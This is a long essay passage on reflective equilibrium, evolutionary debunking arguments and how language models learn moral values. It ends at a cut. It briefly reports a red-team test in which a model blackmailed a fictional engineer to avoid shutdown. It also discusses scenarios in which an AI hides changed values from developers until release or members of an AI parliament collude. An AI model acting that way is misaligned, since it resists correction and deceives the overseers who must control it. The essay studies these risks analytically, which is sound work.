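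In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit their initial judgements and makes only minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about such things as psychology, economics and what a person is. They may then abandon any of their initial judgements.

Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium, required background theories to have some support beyond the judgements they are used to defend. Suppose a woman judges that nobody should be very badly off. She defends this with two background theories: that people should be badly off only through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If her only reason for the second theory is her original judgement, she has argued in a circle, and the theories give that judgement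 no further support.

### A model that a computer can run

Descriptions of the method stayed loose for decades, and critics doubted that anyone could make it precise. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered them with a formal model. It has three components:

- The pool is a fixed set of sentences about one topic, together with their negations and a list of which sentences imply which.
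- The commitments are the sentences a person accepts. They can't include a sentence and its own negation, but they may contain less obvious contradictions.
- The theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, which serve as principles. Its content is everything that follows from them.

A score measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

Z = a × A + s × S + f × F

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. The other three terms each have a maximum of 1:

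- **Account:** A = 1 − (d/N)², where N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations separately. The number d rises by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every implication of the theory that the person has not accepted.
- **Systematicity:** S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the theory's content))². A theory does well if a few principles imply a lot.
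- **Faithfulness:** F = 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The person then alternates between choosing the theory that gives the highest score with their current commitments and choosing the commitments that give the highest score with that theory. They break ties at random and stop when neither step changes anything. The process always ends, because every change raises the score and the number of combinations is finite.

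Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences:

- **Judge:** A judge must not frame an innocent person, who would be executed, to save five hostages.
- **Switch:** A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- **Footbridge:** A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley.
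- **Letting die:** One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The fourth sentence implies Judge and Footbridge and contradicts Switch. A person starts by accepting the first three, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The formulas give these scores for two possible theories:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total score |
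|---|---|---|---|
| Letting die | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Judge, Switch and Footbridge as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |

The person adopts Letting die, which also beats every other theory in the pool, and then reconsiders their commitments. Accepting the new principle scores 0.994 if they reverse Switch and 0.966 if they keep it, so they conclude that the bystander must not divert the trolley and make no further changes.

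The three starting judgements did not contradict each other, so a learner that required only consistency could have kept them all. This learner drops the permission to divert the trolley because a single principle covers the other two. Pressure towards systematic coherence can therefore remove a judgement that is consistent with the others.

### How often people end up in the same place

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on a pool of seven sentences. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95% ended at the highest possible score. In another 500 runs with random weights, 88% did. Of these best-scoring end points, 75% in the first set and 65% in the second were full equilibria, in which the commitments match the theory's content exactly.

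More than one position can have the best score. In one of their examples, the starting commitments support two incompatible principles equally well, and a random tie-break decides which one the person adopts.

Freivogel studied this problem on a larger scale, with 26,000 starting points across 13,000 randomly generated pools. He also started from every possible set of commitments in 30 pools, or 2,186 starting points per pool. The table shows how some of his results varied with the weights, listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

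| Weights | One start leads to a single end point | Two starts lead to the same end point | Pairs that are compatible, before and after | Typical number of end points from 2,186 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

People who use reflective equilibrium tend to move closer together but usually do not reach full agreement. With the middle set of weights, 17% of the pairs that began with compatible views ended with incompatible ones. In all 30 pools, every sentence appeared in at least one end point, and so did its negation, so no judgement survived from every starting point.

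These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Freivogel counts only full equilibria, which about half of his 26,000 starting points reached, and he chose his main weights because they produced many full equilibria. He argues that judging the method by its unfinished results would be unfair. That is reasonable for a philosopher who can keep thinking, but a learner may have to act before it reaches equilibrium.

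Freivogel attributes much of the agreement to systematicity, because everyone is looking for theories with few principles and many implications. If he is right, agreement is weak evidence of truth, since two people may converge by throwing out the same awkward judgements for the sake of simplicity. The simulations also used sentences without content, so they cannot show which moral judgements tend to survive.

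The weights matter even in the trolley example. With the weights in the table's last row, keeping Judge, Switch and Footbridge as three separate principles gets a final score of 0.975, while adopting Letting die and reversing Switch gets 0.9725. The permission to divert the trolley therefore survives by 0.0025 points.

### The pond and the famine

We can apply a simplified version of the score by hand to Huemer's conflict between three judgements: that refusing to save the drowning child is seriously wrong, that refusing to give to famine relief is not, and that conspicuousness is irrelevant. This version considers only positions whose commitments and theory match exactly, so account is always 1. Systematicity is 1 for a theory with one principle and ½ for a theory with two. Faithfulness is the share of starting judgements that survive.

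Three theories are available:

- **Always help:** It is seriously wrong to let something very bad happen when preventing it would cost little.
- **Never required:** Failing to help is never seriously wrong.
- **Help the conspicuous:** Failing to help is seriously wrong if the suffering is conspicuous. Failing to help is not seriously wrong if it isn't.

Each theory keeps two of Huemer's three judgements. The first two theories tie, and the third loses because it has an extra principle. Changing the weights can't break the tie, so the learner needs more judgements. Suppose people also judge that it is seriously wrong to ignore a stranger choking at the next table or a driver bleeding by the roadside, but not seriously wrong to ignore an appeal for vaccines abroad.

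| Theory | Judgements kept | Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 4 of 6 | **0.967** | 0.853 |
| Never required | 3 of 6 | 0.950 | 0.780 |
| Help the conspicuous | 5 of 6 | 0.808 | **0.877** |

With the first weights, the learner drops the judgements that excuse people from donating, as Singer does. With the second, it keeps those judgements and drops the judgement that conspicuousness is irrelevant. Both results are consistent, and people's opinions are the same in both cases.

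The result also depends on which cases someone chose to include in the survey, as it did in the charity's survey. If the survey includes a third distant appeal instead of the bleeding driver, Never required keeps four judgements and Always help keeps three. Never required then wins with the first weights, and the learner concludes that letting the child drown was not seriously wrong.

The wording of the principles also affects the result. Someone could combine the two parts of Help the conspicuous into one sentence: failing to help is seriously wrong if and only if the suffering is conspicuous. Its score would then rise to 0.983 with the first weights and 0.927 with the second, and it would win both times. Beisbart and colleagues recognise that counting principles ignores how complicated each one is. They suggest keeping complicated principles out of the pool, but then whoever draws up the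 pool settles part of the moral question in advance.

A wide equilibrium might do better. If a background theory established that conspicuousness can't affect a duty, "Help the conspicuous" would drop out, and "Always help" would win in the table with either set of weights. But under Daniels's requirement, that theory would need support from something other than the judgement that conspicuousness is irrelevant, or the learner would count that judgement twice. Evidence about where an intuition comes from might provide this support, and a debunking argument can enter a wide equilibrium by supplying such evidence.

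### Whether the starting judgements deserve any weight

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral judgement makes it credible. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), a survey of recent work, quotes his later complaint that the method seems to amount to no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Singer also worries that many of these judgements are emotional responses that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist.

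T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's main defenders, replies that the justification comes from the process, in which people learn more about their judgements and may change them. Knight adds that filtering out bad judgements beforehand would require moral and epistemic standards, which are themselves under discussion.

In the formal model, someone who agreed with Brandt that starting judgements have no standing could set the weight on faithfulness to them to zero. Every theory with a single principle would then get a perfect score, as long as the person accepted all of its implications and nothing else. "Always help", "Never required" and any simple principle of cruelty would tie. So Brandt seems right that the method needs credible starting judgements and can't itself make them credible. His objection is less useful as advice to a learner, because without the influence of those judgements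 the score can't distinguish between simple theories.

### Monstrous equilibria

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone who judges that killing at random is morally required. This person could be calm, well informed, disinterested and entirely confident, so the judgement would pass Rawls's tests. In the formal model, a person whose starting commitments were exactly what a principle requiring random killing implies would score 1 on account, systematicity and faithfulness, and would never have a reason to change them.

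Knight compares such a person to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, whose conclusions are unreasonable even though the scientist seems to follow the right procedure. Scanlon answers that we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that they are justified in the principles they reached, because we can still ask whether they started in the wrong place.

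This means defenders of the method don't have to endorse random killing, but they also concede Kelly and McGrath's point that reaching equilibrium isn't enough for justification. People can at least compare the killer's judgements with their own, but a learner trained only on the killer's judgements would have nothing to compare them with, unless its background theories gave it grounds for suspicion.

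### Different starts, different ends

Freivogel's results confirm that different people, and sometimes the same person, can reach different equilibria. Rawls expected this and left the question open. Scanlon recommends tracing where two people diverged and asking whether either would now decide differently. If both sets of decisions still look sound, he thinks we should accept that more than one view is justified. Freivogel also favours this pluralism.

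Brun and colleagues describe two other responses. Folke Tersman argues that when equally competent people disagree about a judgement, neither side should use it as a starting point. This makes radically different equilibria less likely, but it leaves fewer judgements for deciding between theories, so more theories will remain tied. Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter simulated people who take account of each other's verdicts, and found that groups with more communication were more likely to settle on the same principle. The simulated people partly follow precedent, so their agreement need not mean they have found a better principle.

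Philosophers can be pluralists and develop both positions without choosing between them. But a learner that distributes a relief budget has to choose between "Always help" and "Help the conspicuous", or find a rule for dividing the money between them, and reflective equilibrium does not supply that rule.

Other critics think the wide version accommodates so much that it has little content of its own. If someone objects that intuitions are unreliable, its defenders add the objection to the background theories and keep using the method. Singer called the result "close to vacuous". McPherson (2015), in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method neither explains how moral knowledge is possible nor settles the main disputes about how to do ethics.

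Scanlon accepts much of this but points out that the method still rules out declaring any class of judgements justified before the process begins, or barring any class from it altogether. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, go further and argue that one version of the method can meet all the main objections, partly because they separate it from coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. This is a significant setback for anyone who hoped that coherence alone could tell a learner which values to keep.

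### Is training a language model like this?

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes that developers of language models have already arrived at something like Rawls's method without intending to. His main example is Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution, and then trains on the results. He matches the parts roughly as follows:

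| Part of the method | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Initial judgements | The raw text from which the model first learns |
| Considered judgements | Raters' comparisons, selected examples of good answers, first drafts of constitutional principles |
| Principles | The constitution, the aims built into a reward model, the trained model's own tendencies |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, but also constitutions and reward models |

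He also compares red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to a philosopher's search for counterexamples. In one such test in 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Brophy takes this as a sign of disequilibrium between the model's principles and its judgements under stress. The model may instead have had coherent principles and failed to act on them, as when someone who sincerely condemns lying lies in a panic.

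The comparison works best for single steps. Fitting a reward model resembles looking for a theory that accounts for a person's fixed commitments, while training on a constitution resembles changing those commitments to fit a fixed theory. Reflective equilibrium requires going back and forth between the two. Training uses the reward model's score even when a rater disagrees, without asking the rater to reconsider, and it does not revise the constitution when following it leads to a bad answer.

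Brophy identifies fixed constitutions as the main gap between training and reflective equilibrium. He suggests software that looks for contradictions between a model's judgements and its principles, and prompts people to review the constitution when a conflict persists. This would bring training much closer to the method. He warns that a numerical measure of coherence could oversimplify the moral theories it is meant to represent.

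Another problem is that constitutional principles appear in three rows of his table. If the same document serves as a judgement, a principle and a background theory, its agreement with itself provides no independent support. Daniels's requirement would exclude it from at least one of those roles.

Brophy lists other differences. He thinks language models lack understanding and moral agency, so their designers do the reflecting. Developers also mostly want acceptable behaviour, while philosophers want justified beliefs. He still argues that a training process with the right structure can inherit some of the method's justification. That seems too generous, because much of the justification depends on the starting judgements. A company could faithfully go back and forth between the judgements of a narrow group of raters and a constitution written to suit them, and end up with a very stable version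 of that group's opinions.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of a closer relative of reflective equilibrium. They study how language models can become more accurate without anyone supplying correct answers. The model looks for a set of answers that are likely to occur together. The coherence of the set is the logarithm of

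P(answer 1) × P(answer 2, given answer 1) × P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) × …

One procedure repeatedly picks a question and generates a new answer to it in light of the current answers to all the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that penalise complicated sets of answers, the one with the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy measures coherence using the probabilities that most closely match the source of the correct answers. In practice, they use a pretrained language model's probabilities.

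According to the proof, coherence helps the model find the truth, but only if its starting probabilities are good. Brandt's objection therefore has an exact counterpart here. For factual questions, researchers can measure how good these probabilities are by checking some of the answers. To check the judgement that refusing to give to famine relief is not seriously wrong, they would first have to agree on whether it is correct.

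## Can the origin of an intuition show that it should go?

Reflective equilibrium depends on starting judgements that deserve some trust, but the method cannot show which ones do. Evidence about where the judgements come from might show this. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its support because its cause does not track the truth.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

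Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

- **Causal premise:** A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** That process does not track the truth on the subject.
- **Conclusion:** The belief is unjustified.

A successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false. Huemer gives the example of incest. Evidence that biology or culture produced the feeling that incest is wrong is a reason not to rely on the feeling, but it isn't evidence that incest is permissible. Finding a cause that has nothing to do with truth also isn't enough to debunk a belief, since every belief has many such causes. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to relativity. The cause has to explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth is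 needed to explain it.

Debunkers usually cite natural selection. Selection should produce fairly accurate beliefs about predators, because animals that misjudge where predators are are more likely to be eaten. But beliefs about value set an animal's goals, and selection favours whatever goals lead to more offspring, whether or not those goals are good. Charles Darwin thought that if people had evolved to be more like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

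The epistemic premise assumes that there is a moral truth to track. Kahane argues that debunking arguments therefore have no force against someone who thinks that people's own attitudes determine what is valuable. If a value learner's job is to find out what people value, the origin of their values doesn't make its findings wrong. It should then discard an intuition only if the people who hold it would give it up on learning where it came from. Dale and Saad point out that some people might, because they want their values to take account of the best evidence.

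### Greene's case against rules against harming

Local debunking arguments target a particular group of beliefs, while global ones target all beliefs about morality or value. The best-known local argument is Greene's. On his dual-process account, judgements that it is wrong to harm one person to help more people come mainly from fast emotional reactions, while judgements that it is permissible come mainly from slower, deliberate weighing of harms and benefits.

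Berker (2009) reviews the evidence in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of nine people, and then of nine more, while each considered more than fifty dilemmas. They classed a dilemma as personal if the act would seriously injure a particular person and did not just deflect an existing threat. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley is personal, while steering the trolley onto another track is impersonal. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal dilemmas produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory.

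Reaction times seemed to fit too. People who called a personal harm "appropriate" took 6.8 seconds on average, while those who called it "inappropriate" took 5.0. Greene's team inferred that the slower group needed the extra time to override an emotional reaction.

The reaction-time result did not hold up, because it depended on dilemmas that almost everyone rejected at once, such as one about pushing a hated boss off a building just to be rid of him. These quick rejections lowered the average time people took to answer "inappropriate". When Greene's team left these dilemmas out, no reliable difference remained. Other researchers reanalysed the data in 2009 and concluded that it contradicted the prediction.

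Other parts of the evidence are mixed:

- Five moral philosophers classified the original dilemmas. A majority of them thought that only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas common to both experiments set a rule against harming against the greater good.
- In a larger scanning study, activity in one area associated with emotion predicted the answers that favoured the greater good.
- When people had to perform a demanding mental task at the same time, they took longer to favour the greater good but did so just as often. Greene's account predicts the delay, but it also predicts that such answers should become rarer.

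Berker still thinks the scans suggest that something like the dual-process account may be true. Greene gave up his definition of a personal dilemma and looked for a better one. *Does autonomous moral reasoning favor consequentialism?* (Turan, 2022) describes a 2009 study in which Greene's team varied the footbridge case. The killer's distance from the victim made no significant difference, and neither did the use of a pole instead of hands. It did matter whether the killer's muscles supplied the force, as with a pole, or a switch opened a trapdoor. Greene later reported that this personal force matters mainly when the killer also uses the victim as a means.

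| How the one person dies | Used as a means? | Personal force? | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes him off the footbridge so that his body stops the trolley | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Someone running to reach a switch knocks him off the footbridge | No | Yes | 81% |
| Someone diverts the trolley onto a loop of track, where his body stops it | Yes | No | 81% |

Greene attributes this pattern to an emotional alarm that detects planned violence but not harmful side effects. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, so natural selection would have favoured an alarm against harming others this way. Singer argues that it doesn't matter morally whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

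### What the science contributes

Berker argues that the brain scans add nothing to this argument. Emotion is not in itself a sign of error, since many philosophers think that people recognise moral truths partly through their feelings. An evolutionary origin cannot discredit only the emotional verdicts, because evolution also produced the ability to weigh harms and benefits. The argument needs the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant, which no brain scan could establish. If that premise is true, verdicts that depend on personal force are suspect whether they come from emotion or calculation.

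A defender of rules against harming can also use this argument against the other side. Perhaps the people who favour pushing the man are overlooking something that matters, such as the fact that a benefit to five people does not compensate him. Deciding which side responds to the wrong features means returning to the original dispute.

People may also be objecting to something other than force. In the 2009 study, participants who weren't sure that pushing the man would save the five were more likely to condemn it, so some of them may have been judging a different outcome from the one the researchers intended.

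Greene answered in 2014 that the science still matters, because people don't know which features of a case sway them until someone runs the experiment. He added that quick reactions are poor guides to unfamiliar problems, for which neither evolution nor experience has prepared them. Greene and Berker both seem partly right. Berker accepts that neuroscience can suggest where to look, and a learner can find out from an experiment that approval falls from 81% to 31% when a plan to use someone also involves personal force. But judging whether the fall is a mistake takes a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot get such assumptions from behaviour.

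Even when people agree that a factor is irrelevant, its influence on an intuition may be weaker evidence against that intuition than it seems. In *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, Demaree-Cotton now rejects an assumption from her earlier work on framing, that a belief must come from a defective process if it would have been different without some irrelevant factor. Knowing that the belief would have been different shows very little about how the person actually reached it. *Defending Moral Judgment* adds a dilemma for anyone who hopes to debunk large parts of morality. Framing effects are clearly defective influences but too small to leave most beliefs unjustified, while the automatic reactions on which people mainly rely have a large influence but are not all defective.

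### From kin to everyone

In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used evolution to defend universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Natural selection easily explains why people put themselves first and favour their kin, since both habits help spread their genes. Concern for strangers on another continent, who will never help them in return, is harder to explain this way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concluded that the evolutionary explanation undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. The same reasoning counts against favouring one's family, so a learner that accepted it would drop partiality and keep impartial concern.

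Kahane had already objected to Singer's use of this contrast. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells the man that his own grass is nothing special, and that if he counts any he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Similarly, if selection discredits concern for one's kin, using reason to extend that concern to everyone does not justify it. Impartial benevolence also needs some account of what is good for people, and selection explains the belief that pain is bad as easily as it explains love of one's children.

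This problem also seriously weakens the debunking of proximity bias. Greene is uncomfortable with the idea that we can ignore distant children merely because our ancestors could never interact with people so far away. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about the child in front of us. Someone who discards both reactions helps nobody. A learner faced a similar choice with the drowning child and the famine appeal, between always helping and never having to help, and evolutionary history does not settle it in Singer's favour.

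Some philosophers accept this spread and apply debunking to all moral beliefs. Joyce argues that we can explain all our moral beliefs without supposing that any of them is true, so none of them is justified. Sharon Street extends the argument to all values and poses a dilemma for anyone who believes that values are independent of our attitudes. Either natural selection led us to track those values, which is a scientifically poor explanation, or it pushed our judgements in directions unrelated to them, in which case nearly all our value judgements are probably wrong. Street finds that conclusion implausible and infers that values depend on our attitudes. But on that view there is no independent moral truth, which local debunking arguments need for their epistemic premise.

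Someone who uses the evolutionary origins of intuitions to debunk only some of them has to explain why the same argument doesn't debunk them all. Kahane thinks this may be possible, because evolution explains some moral beliefs better than others. But he doubts that anything resembling utilitarianism would be left, and suspects that the surviving view would be "more Nietzsche than Singer".

Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* argues that the global argument fails because nobody can show that evolution led us away from the moral truth without assuming something about what that truth is, and the argument suspends every moral belief that could supply the assumption. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* disputes the causal premise. If people sometimes hold a moral belief because they have grasped a good reason for it, a purely evolutionary explanation of that belief is as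 incomplete as a purely evolutionary explanation of why competent mathematicians believe their theorems. This reply works only if people do grasp such reasons, which Joyce and Street doubt.

### Huemer's abstract intuitions

Street compares moral reflection to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Huemer answers with a detective who interviews six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two of them report the same six-character number plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can trust the matching reports, because the chance of any two witnesses picking the same wrong plate at random is about one in 145 million. Similarly, correct intuitions should fit together even if most intuitions are wrong.

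The analogy assumes that the errors are independent, and a shared evolutionary past is more like witnesses who agreed on a story beforehand. Huemer has another reply that handles this better. The main biases push in predictable directions, so we can identify the intuitions that they would not produce. He recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and distrusting any that

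- few people outside one's own culture share, or that flatter that culture
- favour behaviour that helps people reproduce
- favour oneself over others.

These tests count against the belief that human interests matter vastly more than those of animals, and Huemer expects them to overturn most conventional sexual morality. They also lead him to prefer abstract intuitions to intuitions about particular cases, because abstract principles arouse less emotion and our distant ancestors probably did too little abstract reasoning for natural selection to shape it.

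Abstract principles have their own weakness, which is that people test them only against typical cases. It seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. Then someone describes two assassins who fire at the same man, where the bullet that arrives first kills him but the other would have done so a moment later. Huemer therefore puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which restrict moral theories without calling anything good or bad. He lists six:

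1. "Better than" is transitive.
2. Two things that are alike in every non-evaluative respect are morally alike.
3. If A is permissible, and B is permissible given that one does A, then doing both is permissible.
4. If A is wrong and B is wrong, then doing both is wrong.
5. Adding something valuable to a situation, without making anything in it worse or adding anything bad, makes it better.
6. Choosing A and B over A and C has the same moral status as choosing B over C when one knows that A is the case anyway.

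These can overturn firm moral judgements, even though they look harmless. If an extra life worth living is valuable, the fifth implies that mere addition makes the world better, which is a large step towards the repugnant conclusion. The fourth creates a problem for rules against harming. Suppose a rule forbids harming one person to give someone else a slightly greater benefit, and two buttons affect Maya and Tom as follows.

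| Buttons pressed | Effect on Maya | Effect on Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The first | −1 | +2 |
| The second | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

The rule forbids pressing either button, so by the fourth principle it is wrong to press both, even though both people would gain. A weighted aversion to harming has a similar problem. If harms count three times as much as benefits, each press scores 2 − 3 = −1. Together they score −2 if the learner judges them separately, but +2 if it treats them as one act. A defender of the rule could say that the second press no longer counts as a harm if the first has compensated for it, but this requires judging whole plans, which caused difficulties in the cases of the marksman and the two skiers. Huemer leaves open whether such a defence succeeds.

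Turan accepts Huemer's preference for abstract intuitions but denies that it favours the greater good over rules. The principle that one must not use people merely as a means is as abstract as the principle that one should produce the most happiness, and it seems no more likely to be a product of evolution. This is a fair objection to Greene. The method is also limited, because the safest intuitions are purely formal and, as Huemer concedes, cannot produce a moral system by themselves; a learner that kept only those would have no reason to prefer saving a child to letting the child drown.

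### Rini's regress

Regina Rini argues that local debunking can never finish. Yeo's *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments* explains this challenge using an experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues, in which people's verdicts on the loop version of the trolley problem depended on which case they had read before it. To conclude that these verdicts are unreliable, one has to assume that moral truth does not depend on reading order.

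Rini thinks this assumption rests on other moral judgements, such as the judgement that an act can't be wrong when we read about it first and permissible when we read about it second. She compares the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, who must already know which objects are spiders. But if some moral judgements are unreliable, similar ones may be too. The debunker should therefore check the judgements behind the assumption, which requires further moral judgements, and so on without end.

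Yeo replies that we may simply see that moral truth cannot depend on the order in which we read cases, because two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. This principle is close to Huemer's second formal intuition. Rini doubts that the idea of morality rules out dependence on order, since some pairs of "if" statements seem true in one order and not in the other. Her doubt is coherent, but it is hard to take seriously when the question is whether it is wrong to kill someone.

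Yeo also points to debunking arguments that avoid the regress because they concern mistakes about ordinary facts. Elizabeth O'Neill argues that sympathy is a poor detector of pain: people attribute less pain to members of other groups than to their own, and feel sympathy for robots that are treated violently. If a man thinks that a foreigner's injury matters less because it hurts less, a learner can correct him without taking a position on the nature of morality, because he already believes that pain matters and is wrong about how much the foreigner feels. This is the safest use a learner could make of debunking, but it can't correct a man who knows that the pain is equal and cares less anyway.

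### What these arguments could do to an AI's values

Debunking arguments could change an AI's values even if they are unsound, because the system might find them persuasive. Dale and Saad think this is likely enough that any complete approach to alignment has to deal with it.

One of their examples starts with François Jaquet's argument that people's bias in favour of their own species comes from tribalism, and that beliefs based on it are therefore unjustified. Suppose developers train a system to accept this argument, and the system is right to accept it. It might then notice that loyalty to friends and family also grew out of tribal feeling and drop that too, although beliefs about their importance may well be warranted. Pressure towards systematic coherence makes this mistake more likely, because "distrust whatever tribalism produced" is a simple principle that treats similar cases alike.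 To avoid the mistake, the system would have to recognise a relevant difference between the two loyalties, such as the history that friends share and members of a species do not.

A system could also pass every test during training and first encounter a debunking argument after deployment. Its values might then change when nobody is checking for it. Developers could try to keep such arguments out of the training data, but the premises appear throughout ordinary writing about evolution and knowledge, and a capable system could put them together. It might also notice that the arguments were missing and infer that its developers hid them because they would justify a change in its values.

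Training a system on debunking arguments also carries risks. If the system expects developers to reject its new values, it has a reason to hide them until after release. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child in a strict religious home who puts off thinking about her doubts until she has left. A system might also choose which arguments to look for and, through a series of changes that each seem reasonable, reach values that nobody would have approved. It could also apply debunking arguments to its own values, since these come from people who are products of natural selection and who often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth.

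Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. They also want people to be able to correct the system afterwards. Ordinary training on human examples or ratings seems unlikely to teach the right responses, because experts disagree about which responses are right.

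### A parliament of AIs

Their own proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs instead of a single one. The members would differ in design, training data or instructions, and could affect the world only by voting. The parliament would act only when a large majority or all of its members agreed, and developers could retrain or replace members to correct its mistakes. They hope that an argument that persuades one member will fail to persuade another, so that a bad argument leads to inaction instead of disaster.

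They suggest testing a parliament of three copies of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, with one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted no.

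The amount of protection depends on how different the members really are. If a bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of three members independently, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. If they share a weakness because they began as copies of one model, the chance could be close to 10%. Dale and Saad recognise that members might also collude or fall into groupthink, and suggest making them reason and vote separately.

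They acknowledge that the proposal suits only decisions where waiting is safer than acting, so it is unsuitable for driving on a motorway. Waiting also protects whatever values the parliament starts with. If it began with an unjustified bias in favour of its makers' species, a single member who shared that bias could block every attempt to remove it.

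## Which human intuitions do trained language models reproduce?

Language models already learn values, so researchers can test which human intuitions they keep. A developer first trains a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, including many moral arguments. The developer then turns it into a chatbot using people's ratings, written principles or both. Either stage could give a model an intuition or remove one. Models may also become more consistent as they get larger or reason for longer, which would gradually remove intuitions that conflict with others.

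These causes should have different effects. An intuition that comes from the training text should be present before any chatbot training, while one that comes from chatbot training should appear or change during it. If models tend towards consistency, the effect should be greatest where people contradict themselves, and more capable models should contradict themselves less. Most studies test only finished chatbots, so they provide better evidence of which intuitions models kept than of why they kept them.

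### Partiality

Many people who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger would do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models for shifts like this, using 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. They rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

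Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the person affected was close (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5) and least when the benefits were explicit (8.3). The models, on average, shifted most when the benefits were explicit and least when the person affected was close. They therefore reproduce partiality, but it influences them less, relative to consequences, than it influences people. The comparison is rough, because the models' averages come from many more dilemmas than people judged. Some models also differed from the average pattern, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded most to suffering and closeness.

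A model that agrees with people about the original dilemmas may still respond to different details than they do. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, but when closeness was changed, the correlation between its shifts in judgment and people's was only 0.28.

Models also predict more partiality in people than they show in their own decisions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones, and the culprits from strangers to members of the witness's family. The researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

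All six models nearly always judged that reporting a crime was right. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. When the witness's best friend had committed a burglary, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgements of what is right than to their predictions about people.

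The model seems to have learned that people are partial to friends and family without adopting partiality as a value. But the culprit in these prompts is the witness's friend or brother, not the model's. Someone who believes in partiality could consistently hold that the culprit's sister may stay silent while an outsider should report the crime. People also expect impartiality from professors and officials, and the model may be answering as if in a similar role. A better test would ask the model to advise the sister.

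### Impartial concern and harm for the greater good

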